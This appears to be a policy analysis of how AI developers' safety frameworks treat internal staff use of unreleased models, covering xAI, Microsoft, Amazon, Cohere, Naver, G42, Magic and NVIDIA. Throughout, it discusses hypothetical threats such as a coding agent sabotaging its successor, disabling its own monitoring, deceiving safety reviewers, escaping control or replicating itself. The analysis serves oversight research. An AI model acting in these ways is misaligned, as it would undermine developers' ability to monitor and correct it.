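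The June edition does refer to the company's own systems once. It says xAI "may" carry out smaller evaluations at certain trigger points, including when "the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". That description should cover giving Grok control of a training cluster, but it might also cover building Grok into a consumer app. xAI does not commit to the evaluation in either case, so the passage counts only as a mention of internal use.

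Timing is a further problem. Immediately after the rule, xAI writes that its evaluations come before "wider deployment" and that it will not release a model to the public without them. Suppose engineers start using a model in early June and it goes on sale in August. If "use" includes theirs, xAI must have judged the risks acceptable by early June, but the evaluations that would support that judgement aren't due until deployment becomes "wider". Until then, xAI could rely on weaker evidence, such as tests of an earlier model or a literature review, and still claim to have followed its framework.

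"Wider" is the third adjective xAI has used for the point at which its checks are due, after "broad" in February 2025 and "extensive" in December. It has never defined any of them by number of users, level of permissions or amount of computing power. Since xAI mentions public release separately, a wider deployment might well include a rollout to the whole staff, though it almost certainly doesn't include use by a small team.

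xAI also promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. That is slow compared with the rate at which it produces them. It published the cards for Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August, and Grok 4.7 followed in September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Staff could start and stop using several models between one annual assessment and the next. A released update may trigger a smaller evaluation, but a model that stays inside the company is not a release in the ordinary sense.

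For internal use, the June edition is on balance a step back. It bans using models with unacceptable risks, but xAI has published no criterion for what is unacceptable, so outsiders can't check a claim that a model's risks are acceptable. The December sentence was vague, but a regulator or a journalist could at least have asked the yes-or-no question of whether xAI had reviewed Grok for oversight evasion before giving it to most of the staff.

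### What the Grok model cards report

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page describes its model cards as covering capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and intended use. Internal use is not on that list. The two cards from the summer of 2026 nevertheless contain a good deal about it, because xAI advertises Grok's ability to do the company's own research as a selling point.

The clearest case is an experiment in which xAI asked an unreleased version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs Grok Chat. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements, discarded those that brought no measurable gain, and opened seven pull requests. xAI reports that three of them are now used in production. The system reads users' prompts 3.1% faster and generates text 1.5% faster, which are modest gains.

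Probably no edition of the framework required a review of this work beforehand. One model running for five hours is hardly an "extensive rollout" or a "wider deployment", although the June rule on use would apply if it covers xAI itself. Yet the model's code now handles the messages of people who have never heard of the experiment. In this case the reach of the model's output mattered far more than the number of employees who used it, but xAI's three adjectives seem to refer to the scale of the rollout. As a safeguard, xAI required the model to verify its gains before proposing a change, and four of the seven proposals are not reported as in service. But the card contains no account of who approved the other three, or whether anyone checked for hidden flaws as well as speed.

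xAI also used Grok 4.5 to help train its successor. The older model produced worked examples of reasoning, software engineering and office tasks for Grok 4.6 to learn from, and other automated checks screened out problematic ones. Nothing in the card suggests that this went wrong. It is, however, the kind of access that lies behind Anthropic's worry about sabotage.

xAI measures how far Grok can take over such work with 29 tasks from its engineers' daily routine, including debugging training infrastructure, auditing training data and finding out whether a model in training has learned to cheat its reward. Grok 4.3 scored 40.6%, Grok 4.5 57.1% and Grok 4.6 61.1%, ahead of every competitor xAI tested. xAI presents these results as a measure of progress towards models that improve their own training. It doesn't set a score at which it would restrict what Grok may do inside the company, whereas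 Meta at least publishes thresholds for automated research.

The August card also says that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and cites the June edition as the document that defines them, but that edition contains no numerical thresholds. In the February 2025 draft, xAI had suggested 15% as an example threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, and noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. Comparing this score with the draft threshold is not quite fair, since the threshold was apparently meant for a model with its safeguards on and xAI ran this test with them off. But some of xAI's own staff and outside testers can use a version without safeguards, so this is the relevant score for internal use.

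Neither card gives the share of xAI's code that Grok writes or describes a risk review of internal use. No card for Grok 4.7 appears to be public yet, and xAI doesn't seem to publish a separate framework for California. Large developers must send the state summaries on internal use every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and any assessment of how xAI's staff use Grok may be in those summaries.

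## What deployment means in Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks

Microsoft's and Amazon's safety frameworks have never included a sentence about internal use, whereas xAI's had one that was later removed. Both frameworks require a decision before "deployment", but neither defines the word. The companies' own engineers must wait for that decision only if internal use counts as deployment.

Microsoft published the first edition of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and revised it a year later (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's newer framework has the same title but is a separate document. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 as well (Amazon, 2025). It promised to revisit the text at least once a year but does not appear to have issued a second edition.

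The words most likely to describe internal use do occur in these texts, though mostly in other senses.

| Word | Microsoft, 2026 edition | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Experts, testing, audits and channels for raising concerns | Benchmarks, testers, threats and computer systems |
| Employee | People who may report concerns | People whose access to sensitive resources Amazon monitors |
| Use | Mostly use by customers; one mention of models "developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft" | Mostly use by malicious actors |
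| Deploy | The event that needs approval | The same, in one place as "publicly deployed" |
| Release | Gradual release to trusted users | Models may not be "publicly released" without safeguards |
| Available | General availability, and how Microsoft makes a model available | Research and tools that the public already has |

### From the first test to the decision

Microsoft assesses models in two stages. It first screens a model with benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. If the model shows "frontier capabilities", evaluators assess specific dangers in more depth, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They may fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or have several agents work together, to find out how much it can do. Engineers using the model internally could do the same, so the results are more informative about internal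 use than Meta's cyber tests on a base model.

Under Microsoft's framework, evaluators rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and enough mitigation to bring its rating down to medium. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then decide on a recommendation for deployment.

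Amazon evaluates frontier models during training and again before deployment, with no screening stage. In the pre-deployment round, it uses a "maximal capability evaluation" to look for the most a model can do and a safeguards evaluation to test the protections. If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluators report to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president for the model development team. Senior leadership then approves the mitigations and makes a "go/no-go decision".

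| Step | Microsoft, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that teams are optimising for frontier capabilities or expect to have them, and any with more than 10²⁶ operations of pre-training | Those that fall under frontier AI laws, and large fine-tunes | Amazon's own frontier models |
| First assessment | During pre-training | During pre-training | During training |
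| Trigger for deeper assessment | Frontier capabilities | Frontier capabilities | None needed |
| Repeat assessments | Both stages at least every six months | Screening every six months; deeper assessment after material changes to a deployed model | Before major updates to a deployed model |
| Who decides | Executives in charge of AI governance | The same | Senior leadership |
| What the decision permits | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment, which Amazon also calls launch |

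Three of Microsoft's changes in 2026 affect models that stay inside the company. The most helpful is an extra round of screening after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. A model becomes useful to engineers at that stage, so Microsoft should know something about its abilities before they start relying on it. But engineers don't have to wait for the results unless their use counts as deployment.

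The other two changes reduce the coverage of internal models. In 2025, Microsoft screened any model its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, whether or not they planned to sell it. Now the main criterion is whether a model is subject to the frontier requirements of laws such as California's, so whether the framework covers a model that never leaves the company depends on how those laws treat it. Microsoft also used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so when the risk profile of a "deployed model" changes materially, for example because users can now fine-tune it. If internal use isn't deployment, Microsoft could give an in-house agent powerful new tools without having to repeat the assessment.

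The 2026 edition is also vaguer about when the deeper assessment starts. A footnote in the 2025 edition defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one general ability, or better performance in most general abilities. Microsoft still uses the term but has removed that definition.

### Whether staff use counts as deployment at Microsoft

There is a good case that "deployment" in Microsoft's framework includes internal use. The 2026 edition describes loss of control as a situation in which a model, "when deployed", can no longer be reliably directed, modified or shut down. If deployment meant sale to customers, this description would exclude a model that escaped control on Microsoft's own computing clusters before launch, and Microsoft is very unlikely to have wanted that. The framework also mentions "external system developers and deployers",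 and there would be little reason to specify "external" if all deployers were outsiders.

Microsoft also uses the word this way in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which describes a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the company's general rulebook for AI. One chapter of the Standard has rules for when Microsoft "deploys" other companies' AI applications for its employees. In a case study on engineers who use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Microsoft calls the arrangement an "internal deployment".

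The Standard's chapter for developers covers Microsoft's own models, which the chapter on other companies' applications does not. The developer chapter applies when Microsoft builds an AI application and gives it to employees. According to Microsoft, following the Standard's requirements for models leads teams to the same expectations as the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model that Microsoft builds for its own staff could therefore fall under the framework through the Standard.

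However, Microsoft lists models that it has "developed, used, and deployed", as if use and deployment were different. Perhaps "used" refers to models that Microsoft gets from other companies, but the framework doesn't explain the distinction. The safeguards it lists for deployment are also mostly meant for customers. They include refusals of harmful requests, documentation for those who build on the model, and abuse monitoring under Microsoft's product terms.

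On balance, the wider reading fits Microsoft better, because the narrower one makes its account of loss of control very odd. But the strongest support for the wider reading is a report about a different set of rules, published more than a year after the first edition. An executive who wanted to use a new model internally before approval could still point to the lack of a definition.

Even the wider reading of "deployment" leaves some doubt about when a model would be evaluated. In the GitHub Copilot case study, Microsoft evaluated the tool's capabilities "prior to broad deployment" and piloted it with a few teams first. That is sensible for an assistant that suggests code, but if a model could sabotage its successor, the pilot teams might be where the risk is greatest. xAI's phrase "extensive rollout" raises the same difficulty.

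### Why Amazon's rules are mainly about launch

Amazon's wording, by contrast, suggests that deployment means a public launch, which would not include employees' internal use of a model. Amazon promises in the overview that a model above a threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without mitigation. The governance section says the framework will guide "model development and launch decisions". Staff review test results "during launch processes", and Amazon publishes information about those results in connection with a launch.

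Most of the individual promises use the word "deploy" without qualification, and Amazon has sometimes described its role more broadly. In a submission to the OECD's voluntary *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" and notes that it builds and uses AI across many of its businesses. But it limits the submission to Nova, the family of models it sells through its cloud service. The submission is therefore weak evidence that "deploy" in the safety framework includes staff use, and it doesn't outweigh the repeated references to launch.

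Amazon's duty to secure a model may nevertheless start before deployment. Amazon promises safety and security measures "upon determining" that a model has reached a threshold, which could happen during training. The safety measures are meant to keep users from drawing out dangerous capabilities "following deployment", so they can reasonably wait until then. But somebody can steal an unreleased model's weights, so a finding during training should lead to better protection of the model. Amazon sets no deadline for that protection, however, and doesn't say that staff must stop using the model in the meantime.

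### Thresholds for work done inside the laboratory

Both companies track a capability that is at least as important inside an AI laboratory as outside it. Microsoft calls it "advanced autonomy" and rates it at four levels. A model is low if it can do a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour. It is medium if it can do work that takes a person a few hours but needs help with complex errors. It is high if it can complete general tasks that take a person several days and recover from errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It is critical if it can automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost, greatly accelerating it.

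Suppose Microsoft finishes a model in January that reaches the "high" level, and starts selling it in June. From January, the model could do days of unsupervised work on the code that trains its successor. But the framework's table lists the requirement for that level, "further review and mitigations", as a "deployment requirement". On the narrower reading of "deployment", Microsoft would have to meet it only by June, when the model could already have spent five months doing the work that the threshold is supposed to flag. If Microsoft found the model so useful that it never sold it, the requirement might never take effect.

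A check at launch still has some value, because customers include other AI developers, who could use the model to speed up their own research and may have weaker controls. But the check doesn't cover Microsoft's own use of the model before launch.

Microsoft does have one rule that goes beyond deployment. If it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until better mitigations exist. Both editions contain this promise, and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) repeats it. Microsoft doesn't specify which development would stop. The pause might cover only further training of the risky model, in which case staff could still use the finished version to build the next one. It might instead cover any development that creates the risk, including work on the successor, which would make this the strongest rule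 in the framework for internal use.

Microsoft's framework has another problem with highly autonomous models. After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again to make sure that its "capabilities are rated low or medium". This works for weapons risks, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens can still be a good product. With autonomy, though, customers are paying for the dangerous capability itself. A coding agent rated high because it could do nearly all coding tasks would have to become worse at coding to return to medium. Microsoft could reasonably restrict the agent's permissions instead and argue that the overall risk was now medium, but the restrictions would have to be just as tight inside the company, where engineers have the most reason to loosen them.

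Microsoft may also consider how much a model adds to existing tools. If its engineers already had access to an equally capable model from another company, a new in-house model would add little, and Microsoft could rate its risk lower. That is a fair measure of what changes when the new model arrives, but a less satisfactory measure of the danger, because the other company's model may never have gone through the framework. Microsoft screens models from other companies only if it fine-tunes them with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, or more than a third of 10²⁵ operations if that figure is unknown.

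Amazon's threshold is harder to reach. A model must be able to replace human researchers completely, from the first research to the deployment of new frontier models that pose severe risks. A model that did 80% of the work would not qualify, however much it sped up Amazon's research. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, an assessment of one of the company's models, describes this third area as automated research "for severe risks such as CBRN and offensive security" (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). It is therefore unclear whether a model would qualify if it automated the development of an ordinary but more capable successor.

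Amazon also describes its thresholds as capabilities that could harm the public "if misused". That suits weapons and cyberattacks, where the company tries to keep malicious people from getting the model's help. But Amazon's researchers are not misusing a model when they have it do AI research, so a safeguard against malicious users would not stop them. The risk comes from what follows if the model does the research very well or tampers with the results, and Amazon has no measure aimed at either.

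If its safeguards fall short, Amazon promises only to refrain from deploying the model, not to pause development. If a model crossed the research threshold, Amazon could therefore continue the activity that the threshold describes, at least on the narrower reading of "deploy".

### What Microsoft added on loss of control and manipulation

In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks. In principle, this makes the framework much more relevant to internal use, because a model can get out of control wherever it runs. Microsoft recognises this in its transparency report, writing that agents make guardrails and monitoring more important, "including during pre-deployment testing".

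The additions have little practical effect so far, because Microsoft has set no risk levels for either capability. The framework's appendix describes what a model can do at the low, medium, high and critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. For the two new capabilities, Microsoft says only that it is researching how to evaluate them before deployment and what level of risk to accept. Without a high level for loss of control, no model can trigger the review that a high rating would require. Microsoft says that the changes in the 2026 edition "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

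Two general rules do now apply to the new capabilities. First, Microsoft promises to model the risks of each capability on its list by working out specific scenarios, who or what might cause them, and how likely and severe they would be. These scenarios guide its testing, and a coding agent that disables its own monitoring would be an obvious one to include. Second, Microsoft promises to pause if it cannot mitigate a risk, and this promise doesn't depend on the four levels. If testers found clear signs that a model was escaping control, Microsoft would have to act even without a formal rating.

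Microsoft's definition of harmful manipulation, the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs "at scale", applies less well to internal use. A model that spread false beliefs among millions of customers would qualify. Inside a developer, the greater worry is that a model misleads the five or ten people who decide whether it is safe, which isn't manipulation at scale. The definition of loss of control covers this case better because it mentions "deceptive" mechanisms.

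Microsoft's 2026 edition also no longer mentions automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The 2025 edition had given this monitoring as an example of a safeguard. It could reveal, for instance, that an agent was planning to hide a change from the engineers. Microsoft may well still do it, since the 2025 edition presented it as an example of current practice. But it was the listed safeguard most directly relevant to a misbehaving agent, and Microsoft removed it in the same edition in which the company began to track loss of control.

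### Limits on access and limits on use

Both companies say more about which employees can access a model than about what those employees may do with it. If Microsoft rates a model high for any danger, it limits access to the weights to core research, safety and security teams, and promises protection against insider threats. For a model rated critical, it expects to require tamper-resistant workstations with detailed logs. These measures make theft harder, but as with Meta's 2026 edition, they don't stop other engineers from using the model through an internal tool, and the core researchers keep full access.

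Amazon goes further by restricting who can run a model as well as who can copy it. Its engineers and data scientists must belong to the right permission group and use a hardware security token to "access or operate on any model systems or data". Amazon reviews the groups regularly to keep them as small as possible. Still, a researcher in one of these groups may ask the model for anything, including help with its successor.

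Some of Amazon's ordinary software rules would apply to an agent's work. According to an appendix on existing security practices, two-person rules govern every addition to the company's code. If an agent writes a change and an engineer submits it, a second person must be involved before the change is added. This guards against hidden flaws if the people involved read the code, but it offers less protection if the agent produces so many changes that they approve most of them at a glance.

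Amazon adds that "all software and AI projects" must pass a security and safety review by a central team. An internal coding agent built on a new Nova model would presumably count. If so, this requirement is the closest thing in the framework to a rule on internal use, and it may cover even small projects that never reach customers. But Amazon describes the review in the context of cybersecurity and doesn't connect it to its capability thresholds. A reviewer might check thoroughly whether outsiders could break into the tool without considering whether the model could sabotage Amazon's research.

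Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks both partly govern internal use, on the scale used to grade the other developers. Both limit staff access and include measurements of autonomy or automated research that are relevant to internal use, but neither has an explicit rule on whether that use may go ahead. Microsoft would get the highest grade if its framework defined deployment the way its transparency report already uses the word.

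Microsoft has rules on how its staff use AI, but they are outside the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the GitHub Copilot case study, Microsoft reports that it limited which models could work on more sensitive code and relies on human review, automated tests and security scans before AI-written code goes into use. If applied to a new frontier model, these precautions would address much of the danger from a careless agent, but they might not be enough for a model that understood the tests and tried to get around them. The case study is also about a tool that Microsoft sells, so it doesn't show how the company would handle an unreleased model.

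### What the companies have published about Nova and MAI

Each company ties its public reporting to models that customers can use. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* is the fullest example of this reporting. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, and restates the framework's central rule as a ban on deploying a model that exceeds the thresholds unless appropriate mitigations are in place. Amazon has since assessed Nova 2.0 Lite in the same three areas.

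Like the results of Meta's tests of Muse Spark, such results are also informative about internal use. But Amazon publishes them with the launch, so outsiders learn of them only after any internal use has begun. Amazon would not have to produce a report for a model it kept for its own research.

Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification. The most relevant model it has built is MAI-Thinking-1, which reasons step by step and can read code, edit files, run tests and fix bugs. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's page in the company's online catalogue, advertises coding performance that matches frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. This claim makes the model's autonomy rating worth knowing, but it doesn't establish that the rating is high, since solving benchmark problems is easier than doing nearly everything an expert programmer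 does.

Neither the catalogue page nor Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives a rating on Microsoft's scale for autonomy or any other capability. The card refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. Its section on acceptable use policy has the standard line that the provider, in this case Microsoft, "has not supplied this information".

On the catalogue page, Microsoft warns that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted outside content without human oversight or other controls. It adds that whoever connects the model to tools is responsible for the security of that connection. This clearly divides responsibility between Microsoft and its customers. When Microsoft's own staff connect the model to the company's code, Microsoft is both the supplier and the customer, and the framework contains no specific rule for that situation.

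The transparency report gives some detail on Microsoft's public release of its MAI models. Its longest account covers two image generators, for which the main concerns were violence, nudity and child safety. Microsoft's framework covers none of these. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft reports that the developers looked at harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks and risks from agents. Microsoft first gave the model to selected customers in a private preview, then opened a public preview in August 2026. Its account of the release does not mention whether its own engineers had used the model before those customers did.

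## What NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic say about use by their own staff

None of the other five developers on METR's list has clearly set a rule on whether its staff may use a new model, or for what. Most of them limit which employees can access a model's weights, and a few promise tests whose results would be relevant to internal use. They differ mainly in what they assess. Cohere assesses a customer's application, Naver now assesses a whole service, and G42 and Magic assess the model's abilities. NVIDIA scores a product's purpose, abilities and autonomy together. A company reviews an in-house coding agent only if the agent falls within what that company assesses.

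### Cohere's check before customers get a model

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, announced version 1.0 of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* on 11 February 2025 (Cohere, 2025). This still appears to be the only edition.

In its safety framework, Cohere estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be when a business uses the model. One example is code generation for a customer's developers, who manage the customer's proprietary data. Cohere rates the likelihood that the model introduces a security flaw as medium to high. Cohere's own programmers presumably work near valuable data too, so the example would apply equally to them. But Cohere considers only "the enterprise contexts in which our AI solutions are deployed" and never lists itself among those enterprises.

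Cohere runs a final evaluation when a model is "nearing launch", and the company's chief scientist decides whether the model is "ready to be made available to our customers". A model passes if it shows no significant regressions compared with previously launched versions.

A regression test works for faults such as bias or insecure output, which should not get worse from one version to the next, but it would miss a danger that grows with ability. If a new model could work unsupervised for a week and its predecessor for only an hour, Cohere would record an improvement, and by then its engineers might have been using the new model for months.

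Cohere's framework mentions staff mainly as a security problem. Cohere promises to limit employees' access by role and to grant some permissions only for as long as a task needs them. It adds that "internal access to unreleased model weights is even more strenuously restricted". This limit applies before launch, so the framework partly governs internal use. As at Microsoft, however, engineers could still use an unreleased model through an internal tool.

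Two other passages from Cohere come close to covering internal use. Cohere continuously monitors its internal environment, including its network, devices and personnel, so an agent that began copying files to an unfamiliar server might well set off an alarm. Cohere also says that it constantly evaluates the "tools, techniques, and products" it uses throughout deployment "to identify and mitigate AI risks". This sentence is in a passage on improving risk management, so "tools" more naturally means those Cohere uses to find and reduce risks. If the word also covered an in-house coding agent, Cohere would be promising to assess that agent constantly.

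Cohere's framework has a similar gap. It includes a promise to monitor how people use the company's models, but no promise to monitor use by Cohere's own staff, which would be the easiest to monitor. Where Cohere can see how its models are used, it looks for attempts to draw out harmful content and closes abusive accounts. It can't see use by the many customers who run the models on their own servers.

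### Naver's move from a quarterly test to a review of services

Naver dates its first *AI Safety Framework* to 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit (NAVER, 2024). It is one of the earliest frameworks, although METR's first comparison, two months later, left it out and covered only three other companies. The PDF lists its manager as a safety centre that Naver founded in March 2026, so someone has edited it since June 2024. Its main rules match those in the web version dated 7 August 2024.

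The first edition included an unusual rule that, to guard against loss of control, Naver would aim to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing used in training as a rough indicator of performance. Neither trigger depended on a launch, so a model used only by Naver's engineers would still have been due for evaluation.

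The schedule left gaps. Suppose Naver had finished an evaluation on 1 March and a new model on 10 March. If the new model performed five times as well as the previous one, the next evaluation would not have been due until June, and staff could have used the model in the meantime. If it performed seven times as well, the evaluation would have been due at once, provided somebody had measured the improvement.

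Naver also set no threshold for loss of control and did not commit to withdrawing or restricting a system that came too close to it. It defined the risk as "severe disempowerment of the human species", so a coding agent that sabotaged one training run would fall far short of that.

Only a separate scheme for misuse specified consequences. Under it, Naver would withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards and open certain special-purpose systems "only to authorized users", but it did not specify whether employees needed authorisation. Naver's was the only one of the twelve frameworks in which METR found no security measures for model weights, so it lacked even the indirect limit on staff that the other developers have. The 2024 edition partly governs internal use through its quarterly evaluation, but it did not require Naver to finish that evaluation before staff started using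 a system.

Naver has since dropped the evaluation. *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (NAVER, 2026), dated 7 July 2026, calls the earlier text a beta version and says that the company has built on the "misuse risks" defined there, but it does not mention loss of control. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company has widened its focus from technical models to actual services and their users' experience.

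Naver now assesses risk for each AI service, such as its shopping agent. It considers whether the service belongs to a field that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, how widely people will use it, and how much it could affect them. If a service is in a high-impact field and could strongly affect people, it needs an impact assessment before launch. For every other service, Naver promises suitable safety measures in advance.

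An in-house coding agent would probably fall into Naver's mildest category, "Low AI Service Risk", because only a limited group would use it and its direct effect on the public would be small. Naver would set up some safety measures and deal with further problems after launch. But if the agent wrote software for Naver's next model, a flaw could spread to services that tens of millions of people use. An assessor who considered those indirect effects might choose a stricter category, but the framework does not require assessors to consider them.

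Naver says that it manages the risks of "the AI services that NAVER develops and uses". "Uses" could include use by staff, but Naver also describes the AI it "develops and uses" as "a daily tool for humanity", which fits products better. Its services combine its own models with those of other companies, so "uses" may refer to the other companies' models. It is also doubtful whether an in-house agent counts as a "service".

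Naver's 2026 edition gets the lowest grade, absent, on the strict test for general terms. If "uses" included use by staff, it would get the highest grade and pass the timing test, because Naver promises measures before it launches each service. In its express wording, Naver, like xAI, went from a partial rule to none when it revised its framework.

### What G42 and Magic measure

G42 announced its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* on 6 February 2025. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* still listed it among G42's policies that October. G42 was offering the framework for download in May 2026 and had apparently not published a new edition.

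G42 assesses models for dangerous abilities. According to its framework, as quoted by METR, a model that reaches a threshold "requires substantially enhanced safeguards". The two initial thresholds cover help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. G42's press release also announced thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but the summary on its website lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition, and METR records only the first two thresholds. G42 therefore has no established threshold for autonomous operation, the ability that matters most when a model works inside the company.

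G42 evaluates models throughout their lifecycle, so it could discover a dangerous ability before launch. It then chooses safeguards from two four-level scales. The first level of the deployment scale has basic safeguards. The second adds real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour. These are good precautions for an in-house agent, because they could catch it doing something its users had not asked for. The third adds a phased rollout and tests by people who try to break the safeguards.

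However, G42 presents these measures as protection against misuse, and The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) describes them as meant for products that G42 will deploy "externally". This is a newspaper's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what the framework requires, but it is consistent with the two thresholds, which both concern people who want to use a model to do harm.

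The security scale is more relevant to staff because it covers theft and unauthorised access, whether or not customers have the model. At the third level, G42 uses "multi-party access controls", which normally stop one person from gaining access alone. It also uses a "zero-trust architecture", which checks every request, even those from inside the network. This could restrain an agent as well as an employee, because the agent would need permission for each system it tried to reach. But once an authorised researcher had given it those permissions, the scale would not restrict the work she assigned to it.

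Judging by G42's own summary and METR's quotations, G42's framework partly governs internal use. Its access controls depend on the model's risks and could apply before staff start work, but there is no sign of a decision on the work itself. METR does find that the framework sets conditions for halting both deployment and development. As with Meta, a halt to development would not necessarily stop employees from using a finished model.

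Magic develops coding models, so its own programmers are obvious first users. METR quotes from its *AGI Readiness Policy*, named after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The dangers in the quoted text include automated AI research and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", in which a model copies itself to other servers and keeps itself running, for instance by earning money. A model could pose either danger without having any customers.

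In the passages METR quotes, Magic describes capability levels that would require strong mitigations, but calls them "illustrative". It commits to developing detailed evaluations for these dangers "prior to deploying frontier coding models". If "deploying" means selling, Magic's programmers could use a model for months before the evaluations had to exist. The quoted commitment is to develop the evaluations by then, and it gives no earlier date for running them.

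METR's comparison is more favourable to Magic on one point, finding that its policy has a condition for halting development, though none for halting deployment. It finds the reverse for Amazon, xAI and Naver. For internal use, a halt to development is more useful because it could stop work on the model's successor, where an unsafe coding model might do the most damage. Programmers might still use the model on the company's product during such a halt.

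METR also notes that Magic relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. A developer can run a benchmark as soon as training ends, so Magic could easily make a score the condition for giving a model to its staff. The passages METR quotes don't set such a condition or mention staff use. Judged by those passages, Magic partly governs internal use, because its planned tests of automated research would measure a risk that arises there, but it fails the timing test.

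### How far NVIDIA's limit on access reaches

NVIDIA has the wording closest to a rule on internal use. It makes the chips that most large AI models run on, and it also publishes its own models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which NVIDIA has applied since August 2025, states that the company was not developing frontier models at the time. METR had already counted an NVIDIA framework that March, so the August text is presumably a revision. No later edition appears to exist.

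NVIDIA starts assessing a product in the design phase. It scores the product from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of these becomes the overall score. An agent that can do many undefined tasks and acts without asking its user for approval scores 5 for capabilities and 5 for autonomy. Its overall score is therefore 5, even if it scores only 1 for intended use because NVIDIA has no particular industry in mind. NVIDIA's rule is that an independent committee, such as its ethics committee, should approve a detailed risk assessment for any product that scores 5 overall.

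The text suggests that NVIDIA's engineers do not have to put their own coding agents through this procedure, though it would be a strong rule on internal use if they did. Simkin and colleagues apply the procedure to "products", and the main types they list are all things that NVIDIA provides to others: model files, containers (packages that hold a model and the software it needs), web access to a model, and systems built into machines such as cars. The document does refer once to "AI models deployed at NVIDIA", which taken literally would cover models running inside the company, but the next sentence returns to engineering teams and "their products".

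If a product's score has risen, the committee must approve it again "before the latest version of the product is released". The document doesn't give a deadline for a product that NVIDIA never releases.

An engineer could also lower the agent's score. NVIDIA allows a model to drop from 5 to 4 if the team tests it under defined conditions and then technically restricts it to those conditions. Confining a coding agent to an isolated workspace would be an improvement. But at a score of 4, the business unit's leader, rather than an independent committee, approves the assessment, and that leader may well be the person who wants the agent.

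The rule that does mention staff comes later, in the part on evaluating risk. When a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models pre deployment", NVIDIA promises that "we will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel". Almost every term in it narrows the rule:

- A "frontier" model, by NVIDIA's definition, must exceed the most advanced models in existence. A model that merely equalled a competitor's best would not qualify.
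- "Pre deployment" has no definition. The preceding sentence is about finding risks "before public deployment", which suggests that the limit can end when NVIDIA publishes the model. It does not show whether the limit can end earlier, when staff begin regular work with the model.
- "Initially" means that the restriction is temporary, but NVIDIA gives no minimum period and no test that the model must pass first.
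- "Access to model weights" leaves out access through an internal tool.
- "Essential personnel" could mean ten people or a thousand, much like Meta's "core research team".

The next sentence goes a little further because it concerns something people do with a model. NVIDIA says it will restrict "at-will fine tuning of frontier AI models without safeguards" in NeMo Customizer, its software for adapting models. This is meant to stop people from retraining a model on dangerous tasks or making it refuse less often. NVIDIA may have had other developers in mind, since it offers them this software, but the sentence comes directly after one about employees and makes no exception for them.

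The two sentences would apply as follows to a model that exceeded all other existing models and that NVIDIA had not yet deployed.

| What an employee wants to do | Do NVIDIA's words prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Copy the weights, without being essential personnel | Yes |
| Use the model through an in-house coding tool, without being essential personnel | No |
| Run the model as an agent that works on its successor, as essential personnel | No |
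| Retrain the model in NeMo Customizer so that it refuses less | Yes, unless safeguards are in place |
| Do the same with other software | Not clearly |

The third row matters most because, as at Meta, the people with access are probably also building the next model. Limiting access makes theft and misuse less likely but does little about sabotage or automated research.

NVIDIA would probably not detect those dangers by scoring hazards either. It multiplies a hazard's likelihood by its severity and by how hard it is to observe, for a maximum score of 64. Severity means how long the hazard lasts and how fast it begins, and the formula has no separate term for the amount of harm.

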